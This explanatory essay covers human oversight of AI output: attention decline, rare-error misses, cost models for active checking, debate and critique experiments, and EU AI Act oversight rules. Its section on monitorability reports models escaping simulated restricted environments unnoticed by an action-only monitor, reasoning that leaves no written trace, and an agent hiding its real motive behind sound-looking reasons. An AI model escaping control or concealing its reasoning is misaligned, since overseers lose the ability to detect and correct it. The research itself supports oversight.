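Nurses who skip an independent double-check and developers who turn off permission requests both save effort on a step that rarely finds a problem. Active checking takes more of that effort. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how long people can keep it up, how often the AI is wrong and how much harm a missed error does.

### Attention over a long watch

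In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar operators could work before they began to miss signals. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes his test. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and reported whenever it skipped a step, which it did 12 times in 20 minutes. Some watched for one or two hours without stopping, and others for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. After the first half-hour, people's efficiency fell by about 10 to 15% and stayed low for the rest of the session. Those who took the break recovered fully. Psychologists call this fall in performance the vigilance decrement.

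In one version of the experiment, a telephone message halfway through told participants to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute this to the interruption, because urging people to be attentive did nothing on its own. Feedback on performance also reduced the decline.

Researchers still disagree about whether tired observers lose sensitivity or set a stricter threshold for reporting a signal. Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity usually fell during a watch, with an average effect size of 0.71. Earlier reviews had attributed most of the decline to a stricter threshold, and some researchers have recently questioned the loss of sensitivity again. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking for a while, which reduces both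 catches and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations. A manager could correct a strict threshold by telling people to report more, but someone who has stopped looking probably needs a break or a different task.

Mackworth's figures don't apply directly to reviewing an AI's work. His signal was gone in a second, whereas a report or a piece of code stays on the screen. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the early research that detections do not decline when signals remain in view. But a permission request also stays in view until someone answers it, and Anthropic's testers still rejected fewer dangerous commands later in long sessions.

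Active checking might help if monotony causes the decline, because it gives the overseer something to do. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes overload theories, which hold that performance falls because long monitoring is stressful and uses up mental resources. If that is right, making every check harder would bring the decline on sooner. Occasional active checks among passive ones look safer than all active or all passive checking, though none of these experiments tested that mixture.

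### Errors that hardly ever come

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Overseers of an AI that is nearly always right are also looking for something rare, and Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about this.

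Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but showed no reliable loss of sensitivity. The shift was not reliably smaller among professional screeners and radiologists than among novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

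Such a shift is partly sensible, because when an AI is nearly always right, a vague suspicion that it has made an error is probably a false alarm. But the shift does harm when missing an error is far worse than raising a false alarm, as in screening for tumours or bombs.

Each individual kind of error is rarer still. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time overall could easily make a dozen kinds of mistake, each this rare.

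The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and only inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked. This also raised false alarms. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to respond more slowly, although Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a delay did help. Planting extra test cases among real ones is similar to inserting bursts of targets, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

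Feedback reduces the vigilance decrement, and overseers need it to learn how accurate the AI currently is. However, Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts towards answering "absent" in experiments that gave feedback after every item, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Summaries at the end of a block did not have this effect, but all the evidence on them comes from one publication.

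Answer-first checking might avoid much of this, because the person solves a problem every time instead of searching for a rare mistake. A pharmacist, for example, can calculate each dose before seeing the AI's figure, and a computer can then flag any difference. But if the AI is very accurate, most differences will come from the pharmacist's own mistakes, and after finding 20 of those in a row, the pharmacist may assume that the next difference is their mistake too.

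*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to think active checking could help. In the study, 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in half the displays for some participants and in only 10% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether people had been thinking about the search or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in most of the analyses. If the finding holds up, a task that keeps people's minds on the work should reduce misses. But the study could not assign people to daydream, and finding a T among Ls is duller than most professional work.

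### Effort that people would rather avoid

People tend to dislike mental effort, and active checking usually takes more of it than passive review. In 2010 Wouter Kool and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two packs of cards, both of which involved simple judgements about numbers. People had to switch between two kinds of judgement on 90% of the cards in one pack and 10% in the other. They tended to choose the pack with less switching, although it brought no other reward. In 2024 Louise David and colleagues pooled 170 studies with 4,670 participants and found that the more mental effort a task took, the more unpleasant people found it. This held among professionals as well as students.

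People tend to avoid effort but sometimes choose it, as many do when they solve crosswords for fun. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that people weigh effort against what they gain from it, and an overseer rarely gains anything by checking an answer that turns out to be right.

When an employer makes a check compulsory, people can record it as done without putting in the effort. The nurses in Sydney signed for double-checks that were not independent. Someone overseeing an AI could paste the AI's answer into the box meant for their own, ask a second AI to write the required test, or give the same reason every time. An interface can block some of these shortcuts, for instance by hiding the AI's answer until the person has entered one. People also have less reason to avoid a check that takes less effort. Asking for one expected output is easier to enforce than asking for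 a whole function, and it may catch nearly as much.

None of the trials described so far measured fatigue over a full shift of active checking. Everett and colleagues' physicians worked for an hour, and the simulations in which nurses checked medicines took two. Schlicker and colleagues found no fall in people's unaided accuracy over 40 heart recordings, which is mildly reassuring about short sessions but is little evidence about a full working day. A direct test would assign reviewers to active or passive checking for whole shifts, spread planted errors evenly, and compare performance in the first and last hours. It should also record how often people used a shortcut, because a steady pace could mean they had stopped doing the work.

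### When a check pays for itself

Suppose these limits are manageable and active checking does catch more errors than passive review. It is still worth using only if those extra catches are worth more than they cost, which is the case when

p × c × L > t + (1 − p) × f × M

Here p is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c is the increase in the catch rate, and L is the loss from a missed error. On the right side, t is the cost of the extra time per item, f is the increase in the false override rate, and M is the cost of each false override. The left side is the average saving per item from extra catches, and the right side is the average cost per item of the extra time and extra false overrides.

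In an invented example, active checking raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points (c = 0.2) and the false override rate by 2 percentage points (f = 0.02). A missed error costs $5,000 and a false override costs $500. Active checking takes an extra 15 minutes from someone who costs $80 an hour, which adds $20.

| Situation | AI's error rate | Benefit per item | Cost per item | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
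| Starting figures | 5% | $50.00 | $29.50 | Yes |
| Better AI | 1% | $10.00 | $29.90 | No |
| Better AI, missed error costs $25,000 | 1% | $50.00 | $29.90 | Yes |
| Better AI, extra time costs $5 | 1% | $10.00 | $14.90 | No |
| Better AI, extra time costs $5, no extra false overrides | 1% | $10.00 | $5.00 | Yes |

With the starting figures, the check is no longer worthwhile when the AI's error rate falls below about 3%. For the better AI, cutting the checking time by three-quarters is not enough by itself to make the check worthwhile, because the losses from extra false overrides nearly cancel the savings from catching more errors.

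In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, making people think first raised the share of correct choices by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, and seems to have lowered it by about five points on the rest. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the overall gain is roughly 4.75 points (0.25 × 19) and the loss, not counting the extra time, is roughly 3.75 (0.75 × 5). The difference matches the one-point rise in overall accuracy. An employer would have to decide whether that one point justified the extra time.

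The time active checking takes varies a great deal. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' study took about a minute longer per case when they answered first, while programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent five minutes longer on the hidden defects they resolved than on those they missed.

Even when the formula gives a loss on average, active checking can be worth its cost for some items. Suppose the better AI handles 1,000 items and makes ten errors, five of them in a group of 100 items identifiable beforehand as risky, such as unusual prescriptions. The error rate is 5% in that group and about 0.6% in the rest. Actively checking everything would lose $19,900, but checking only the risky group would gain $2,050. This gain depends on being able to identify the risky items, and the AI's own confidence may be a poor guide.

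The formula also treats c as fixed, although the prevalence effect suggests that it changes with the AI's error rate. Active checking can improve the catch rate only by finding errors that passive reviewers miss. Using Wolfe and colleagues' figures, the improvement could be at most seven percentage points when half the items contain a target and 30 when 1% do. A better AI could therefore increase the potential improvement from active checking, even though each check would be less likely to find an error.

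The formula leaves out what else reviewers could do with their time. If they are already fully occupied, the real cost of a 15-minute check is the value of the errors they would otherwise have caught, which could be far more than $20. It also gives no value to practice. A hospital that wants its doctors to remain able to work without AI might accept a loss on some checks to train them. In the second row of the table, that practice would have to be worth $19.90 per item to cover the loss.

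### How long to keep looking

The formula answers yes or no for one fixed procedure. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks instead how many minutes a reviewer should spend on each draft. The model assumes that a draft has at most one important error and that the chance of finding it rises quickly at first and then levels off. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, V minutes of checking find it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). Write R for the minutes needed to repair an error that the reviewer finds and D for the minutes lost later if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above

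κ / (D − R)

and above that threshold the best checking time is κ × ln(error rate / threshold). Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and D = 600, so an error that gets through costs ten hours. The threshold is then about 0.85%.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
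| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

The last column is surprising. While the AI's error rate is above the threshold, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, because a sensible reviewer responds by checking less. A faster way of finding errors does reduce them, because it lowers the threshold.

Both Lijo's model and the cost formula imply that extra checking stops being worthwhile once the AI is accurate enough. Only the cost formula accounts for false overrides, which decided one row of the earlier table. Lijo does not distinguish active checking from passive review. In the model's terms, active checking is an improvement if it finds more errors per minute than reading does. If it finds more only because it takes longer, a manager could get the same result by having passive reviewers read for longer.

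Overestimating the AI loses more time than it saves. In the example, when a draft has more than an 8.5% chance of containing an error, a reviewer who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per draft. But the total loss is 33.5 minutes when the errors that get through are included.

Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs containing nine figures, some with one planted error. The prompt said that looking up a figure takes three minutes and an uncaught error loses ten hours, so checking everything saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and switched close to that point. In another test, 30% of briefs had an error but the prompt gave the rate as 3%. Compared with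 when it had the true rate, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 such reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

The AI reviewer corrected every planted error whose figures it looked up. People sometimes fail to correct errors even after checking, as some of Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers did. People also get bored, and nobody gives them exact penalties for each check and each error. So the experiment shows that the model's logic can work for a reviewer that follows explicit penalties, but it can't show how much human reviewers would check.

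### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44 changes, up from 21 before the announcement. The paper's main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about half, but this is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use it.

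The company also took on more developers, so the total number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew only by half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so comments are only a rough sign of how closely they looked. Still, if the shares and the totals cover the same periods, the company was releasing about nine times as many changes that no other person had reviewed.

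If active checking had added 15 minutes to each change there, it would have taken each developer about five hours a month before the announcement and 11 hours afterwards. A company that wants twice the output therefore has to set aside twice the time for checking, find faster checks, or decide which changes people don't need to see.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though the cause is uncertain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight points lower for changes with such signs, but this gap vanished when the analysis weighted contributors equally. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. Only about half of these people's changes were reviewed in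 early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference reflects who they are or what they work on. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Among these AI-assisted changes, those by contributors with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those by core members, the reverse of the pattern for changes written without AI.

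Expert reviewers outside software describe the same pressure. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, a comment article from May 2026, Tate and Yang draw on an industry panel and conversations with organisations. They report that someone with little knowledge of a subject can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. They say the author of a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. Reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up, and some burn out and leave. Their replacements may be junior colleagues who trust the AI more. Tate and Yang did no formal interview study, so their account shows that overload happens but not how common it is.

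Experts who review reports would probably take more shortcuts if they had to add active checking without giving up other work. It might help if the report's author had to do the active checking first. For example, a company could require anyone who generates a report to submit their own estimate of its main figures with it. This would slow the flow of documents and give the expert an estimate to compare with the report's figures.

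### Errors that surface later

One reply to these calculations is that skipping checks only appears to save time, because someone will spend that time later correcting the errors. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft after reading it and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to have saved 28 minutes more, but whoever relies on the two wrong figures may lose much more than that.

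How much time AI saves overall depends on how long its errors take to correct. Lijo calculates a break-even point from an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that the AI handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had AI and an introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. Many business mistakes take longer than that to correct, but AI does save time when the errors are trivial.

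By the same reasoning, checking limits how much time AI can save. GDPval, a set of professional tasks compiled by OpenAI, includes tasks that take an expert 404 minutes on average. GPT-5, a model from 2025, needed less than five minutes to produce a version, but reviewing it takes 109 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, the work could go at most 3.6 times as fast. If active checking took twice as long as that review, the limit would be about 1.8. A better model would hardly raise these limits, because checking takes up most of the remaining time.

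The findings of He and colleagues count somewhat against the strong form of the reply. At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers who submitted an AI-written change were also no more likely to follow it within two weeks with a repair than with a new feature. If skipped reviews had let through many obvious faults, those figures should have risen. But they would not capture security holes that nobody has found, code that is becoming harder to maintain, or failures that take a year to appear. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

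A company could learn more by having someone thoroughly examine a random sample of approved work each month without knowing how it was checked. Finding few errors would suggest that the time savings were real, although small samples are weak evidence. If auditors found no serious errors in 300 approved changes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At $5,000 per error, that would cost an average of $50 per change.

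## Scalable oversight: human experiments and the designs they support

Active checking requires people to do part of the AI's task, so it works only when they can do that part. A programmer can work out what a short sorting function should return, but few people could reconstruct a long proof in a field they have never studied, or a large data analysis that an AI agent finished overnight. Researchers in scalable oversight try to solve this problem by using AI to shrink the part that a person has to check.

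### What critique, debate and decomposition leave to the person

Researchers have tested three main methods on people. In critique, an AI points out possible flaws in an output, and the person decides whether each flaw is real. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and the person picks one. In decomposition, an AI splits a question into smaller ones, the person answers some of them, and the AI combines the results.

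A critic reviewing ChatGPT's sorting function from the first section might point out that the last line loses the order, and the programmer would only have to test one input to confirm this. In a debate, one AI would defend the function, the other would offer [6, 8, 1] as a counterexample, and the programmer would decide who was right. Decomposition might divide the review into separate checks of whether the function finds the shared elements, removes duplicates and returns the results in order.

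Critique and debate are passive review unless the procedure also requires the person to produce something, because otherwise the person can simply accept a criticism or pick a side. Decomposition is active checking as long as the person gets some of the smaller questions without answers. All three methods also move much of the search for errors from the person to an AI. If an AI critic misses a bug and flags the variable names instead, a programmer reviewing the code may be worse off than with no critic.

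Early results were mixed. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, introduced CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. It did better than individual people, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that people working with CriticGPT did no better than the model alone.

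Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges when there was no hidden text.

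### Human judges who change their minds

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges without hiding a text from them. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then picked again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

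In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Among people who heard a single adviser argue for one of the answers, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so the debate group went from somewhat below that level to somewhat above it. But the debate group also started lower and had more room to improve, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance.

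After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related claim to see whether they could apply anything they had learned. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a transfer of the benefit, but its statistical test gives no evidence of transfer.

An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had similar results. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single adviser. Hearing both sides therefore seems better than hearing one. Everyone in both experiments gave an initial answer, so we can't tell whether answering first helped. But the results show that people can still improve an answer after committing to it, which Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists rarely did.

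Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI may remove the benefit. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's, from 85.3% to 78.9%. Using several human judges looks more promising. With a weighted vote, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study.

### Evidence without a verdict

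An AI can collect the material a person needs to reach an answer instead of arguing for one. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people working without it.

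The AI did much worse on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. It got 60.5% of those right, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of several people. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then showed separate groups of people different parts of the AI's work on sentences where its confidence was low. Only the version with search results and quoted evidence, but no reasoning or verdict, clearly helped. It raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and left it about the same when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided).

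Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people reliably less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. A version with two opposing sets of reasons, similar to a one-round debate, neither helped nor harmed, and people may have ignored it.

The evidence-only result agrees with Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, though Kornowicz found no benefit when people had to ask for the evidence. When more people rated the hard sentences with evidence on the screen and the AI handled the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

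In a later round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the hard sentences, evidence no longer helped reliably, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. This pattern resembles the expertise reversal effect among trade apprentices. Some of the increase in unaided accuracy could have come from weaker raters leaving the pool, so the increase is only suggestive evidence that practice made people better checkers.

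### Questions split into pieces

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of help on questions where the model GPT-5-mini was unsure. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could be due to chance.

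In the other, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones and gave people the ones it was least confident about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that needed a web search, but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. With only about 15 questions per dataset, each of these changes reflects a handful of answers.

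The gain on long texts is also weak evidence about active checking. People were asked to answer only 0.5% of the smaller questions there, so the model answered nearly all of them. The paper is inconsistent about whether people saw the model's proposed answers. They did according to its method section, but not according to its results section.

In the deception task, splitting questions did not help people judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. The model split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about the AI's behavior. For a suspicious exchange about gardening, it produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was being honest. People can answer every smaller question correctly and still miss a problem that none of the questions cover. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study failed in much the same way when they tested requirements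 that the code met and overlooked the one it broke.

### Help that reduced corrections

Shi and colleagues tested the same two kinds of help on tasks closer to AI safety. They assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets and collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Some questions asked whether a model was lying, whether a plan for a robot was dangerous, or whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its work. Others covered facts, reasoning and knowledge of different cultures. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

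One kind of help showed people three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but without the model's confidence. The other gave people the subtask tool described in the first section, with Google's Gemini as the AI. The figures for questions the models got right are calculated from the published averages.

| Kind of help | Questions | Unaided | With help |
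|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Subtasks | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Subtasks | Gemini right | about 78% | about 89% |

Help made little difference to overall accuracy, but people became much worse at answering correctly when Sonnet was wrong, which is the part of the job that matters for oversight. Their agreeing more often with right answers offset this loss in the overall score. Without help, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. With candidate answers, this fell to about 7%, so nearly half of the possible corrections disappeared.

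The same happened on questions with obvious safety consequences. People judging detailed unsafe plans were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% when they saw candidate answers, and 84.9% when they had subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help, so help seems to have made people more likely to approve plans.

Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate on the screen was right, only 11% of people who picked a candidate chose the right one on the lie-detection questions, and 16% did on a set about which of two replies a person had preferred. Both rates are below chance. The candidates were in random order and the model's ranking was hidden, so the reasons given for its top-ranked answer were probably more convincing.

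The subtask method was meant to be more active, but Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks on the cultural questions, leaving people with none to answer in 86.5% of those sessions. Cultural questions made up almost a third of the total, so the subtask results partly reflect passive review.

Shi and colleagues call the comparisons observational. They recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and their records do not show that anyone was assigned at random. Some groups were very small. Only 11 people rated the robot plans unaided, compared with 43 who had subtasks, so a few careful raters could account for part of the difference. The AI helpers had no web search, while the comparison models did on the factual and cultural questions. The lack of search may help explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on the factual set.

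Data errors can easily distort such comparisons, and the researchers found and fixed two. For one dataset, older ratings were mistakenly included in the unaided group, giving it about seven votes per question instead of three, and larger groups vote more accurately. On the cultural questions, the software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed "1. TRUE" instead of "1: TRUE" or made similar changes. This error produced most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on those questions.

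The unaided raters never saw the AI's answer, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept their own after seeing it. It does show that people had useful judgements to record before the AI's help changed them. Shi and colleagues suggest next testing designs in which people answer before seeing the AI's help, and designs that give them evidence without a verdict. They also had a computer choose between the human and AI answers, mostly by comparing the human's confidence with the AI's. Across 260 combinations of data and method, this was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone.

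### When the record omits the reasoning

Reconstructing an AI's reasoning from a written trace assumes that the trace contains the reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reported in December 2026 that this is becoming less true, and that several of the properties that let people and programs monitor AI are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

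One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out the steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. The best model tested before it managed problems of about six minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models reason better without written steps when the underlying model predicts text better. If so, the gap between what models work out and what they write down will probably grow as they improve.

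Reconstructing an AI's reasoning from its trace can expose bad arguments, but it is a poor way to find hidden motives. A mathematician can reconstruct a proof without knowing what the model did internally, because the proof is valid if each step follows. But if an agent recommends a supplier for a reason it does not write down, then gives four sensible reasons that also favour that supplier, an overseer who reconstructs all four will find nothing wrong.

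Watching only an agent's actions is not a safe replacement for monitoring its reasoning. AISI also asked models to break out of simulated restricted environments while an AI monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, even with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

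Longer traces may also change how readily a reviewer objects without helping them find errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models that checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, using restaurant reviews that exposed every planted error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors whether the trace was absent, short or long. But as the trace grew more detailed, the most affected model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The two frontier models in the test hardly changed. An organisation that uses an AI reviewer to reduce its staff's work should therefore measure how often the reviewer rejects correct answers as well as how often it catches errors.

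### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

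The rule on biometric matches requires independent checks, but the general rule on automation bias requires only awareness, which may achieve little. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could mislead them, but raters who saw the AI's verdict with its reasons still relied on it too much. A provider could satisfy the wording of the general rule with a similar warning, without raising the catch rate. The article sets no minimum catch rate and does not require people to answer before seeing the AI's answer.

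### Six designs compared

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose more demanding measures in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing AI gradually wears down the attention and skill it requires, so developers and employers should plan for this. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no experiment of its own. Most of the designs below appear in it in some form.

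| Design | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first checks on a random sample | People who thought first followed fewer wrong suggestions in Buçinca and colleagues' trial | No overall benefit in the two clinical trials of 2026 |
| Human judgements withheld from the AI | The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial often repeated diagnoses it had seen | Someone has to settle the disagreements |
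| A required diagnostic test | Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers usually recognised a defect once a test exposed it | No trial has assigned people to write tests, and choosing the input is hard |
| More friction for high stakes | The cost formula favours checks where errors are expensive | Someone has to identify the risky cases beforehand |
| Planted errors | Airports and Anthropic have measured catch rates this way | It measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant |
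| Rotation to unaided work | Bainbridge's argument, and the improvement among Jain and colleagues' raters | No trial has followed overseers over months |

Sampling makes answer-first checking practical. Suppose a team approves 2,000 AI outputs a month and people answer first on a random 100 of them. At 15 minutes each, this takes 25 hours instead of 500. But if answering first raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points, doing it on one item in 20 raises the overall rate by only one point, so the sample catches few additional errors.

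It is more useful as an alarm that tracks disagreements, and Schlicker and colleagues' participants had no such alarm. Suppose people normally disagree with the AI on 10% of items, and a fault raises that to 20%. If they review 100 items a month, an alarm set to go off at 17 or more disagreements would catch the fault in about 80% of the months when it is present, and would go off by mistake in about 2% of normal months.

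This works only if neither the person nor the AI sees the other's answer first. An AI that knows what its overseer believes could also tailor its arguments to that belief. Carro and colleagues did not show the debaters the judges' first answers.

Adding a human answer to an AI's can help more than adding a second AI's. In Shi and colleagues' data, a group of people and a model were both wrong on about 22% of the test questions, while Sonnet and Gemini were both wrong on about 25%. When the person and the AI disagree, a third person should probably decide, as in English breast screening. Schlicker and colleagues' participants often gave up a right answer when left to settle the disagreement themselves.

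Required tests can work even when the overseer could not do the task. Someone who could not build a timetable for a large school can still check that no teacher has two classes at once. An AI could suggest unusual cases to test, since most of Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers failed at choosing the case, and the person could write down the right result before seeing the AI's. This division of work looks sensible, but nobody has tested it against passive review. Shi and colleagues similarly suggest that AI should produce evidence, tests or small verifiable tasks so people can assess answers they could not have produced.

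Mitchell and colleagues propose requiring explicit verification before an agent takes a high-stakes step. They also suggest short prompts, such as asking overseers what evidence would change their minds. Support for such prompts is weak, because Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues got contradictory results when they tested a similar exercise. Requiring overseers to list the files that a command will delete would make it harder to give a vague answer.

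The AI's own confidence is a poor guide to which steps need the extra check. On the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study, every measure of confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as a coin toss would. If people checked only low-confidence answers, they would therefore miss many of the errors that matter most. It is safer to choose steps by their consequences and require the check before any action that deletes data, moves money or publishes private information.

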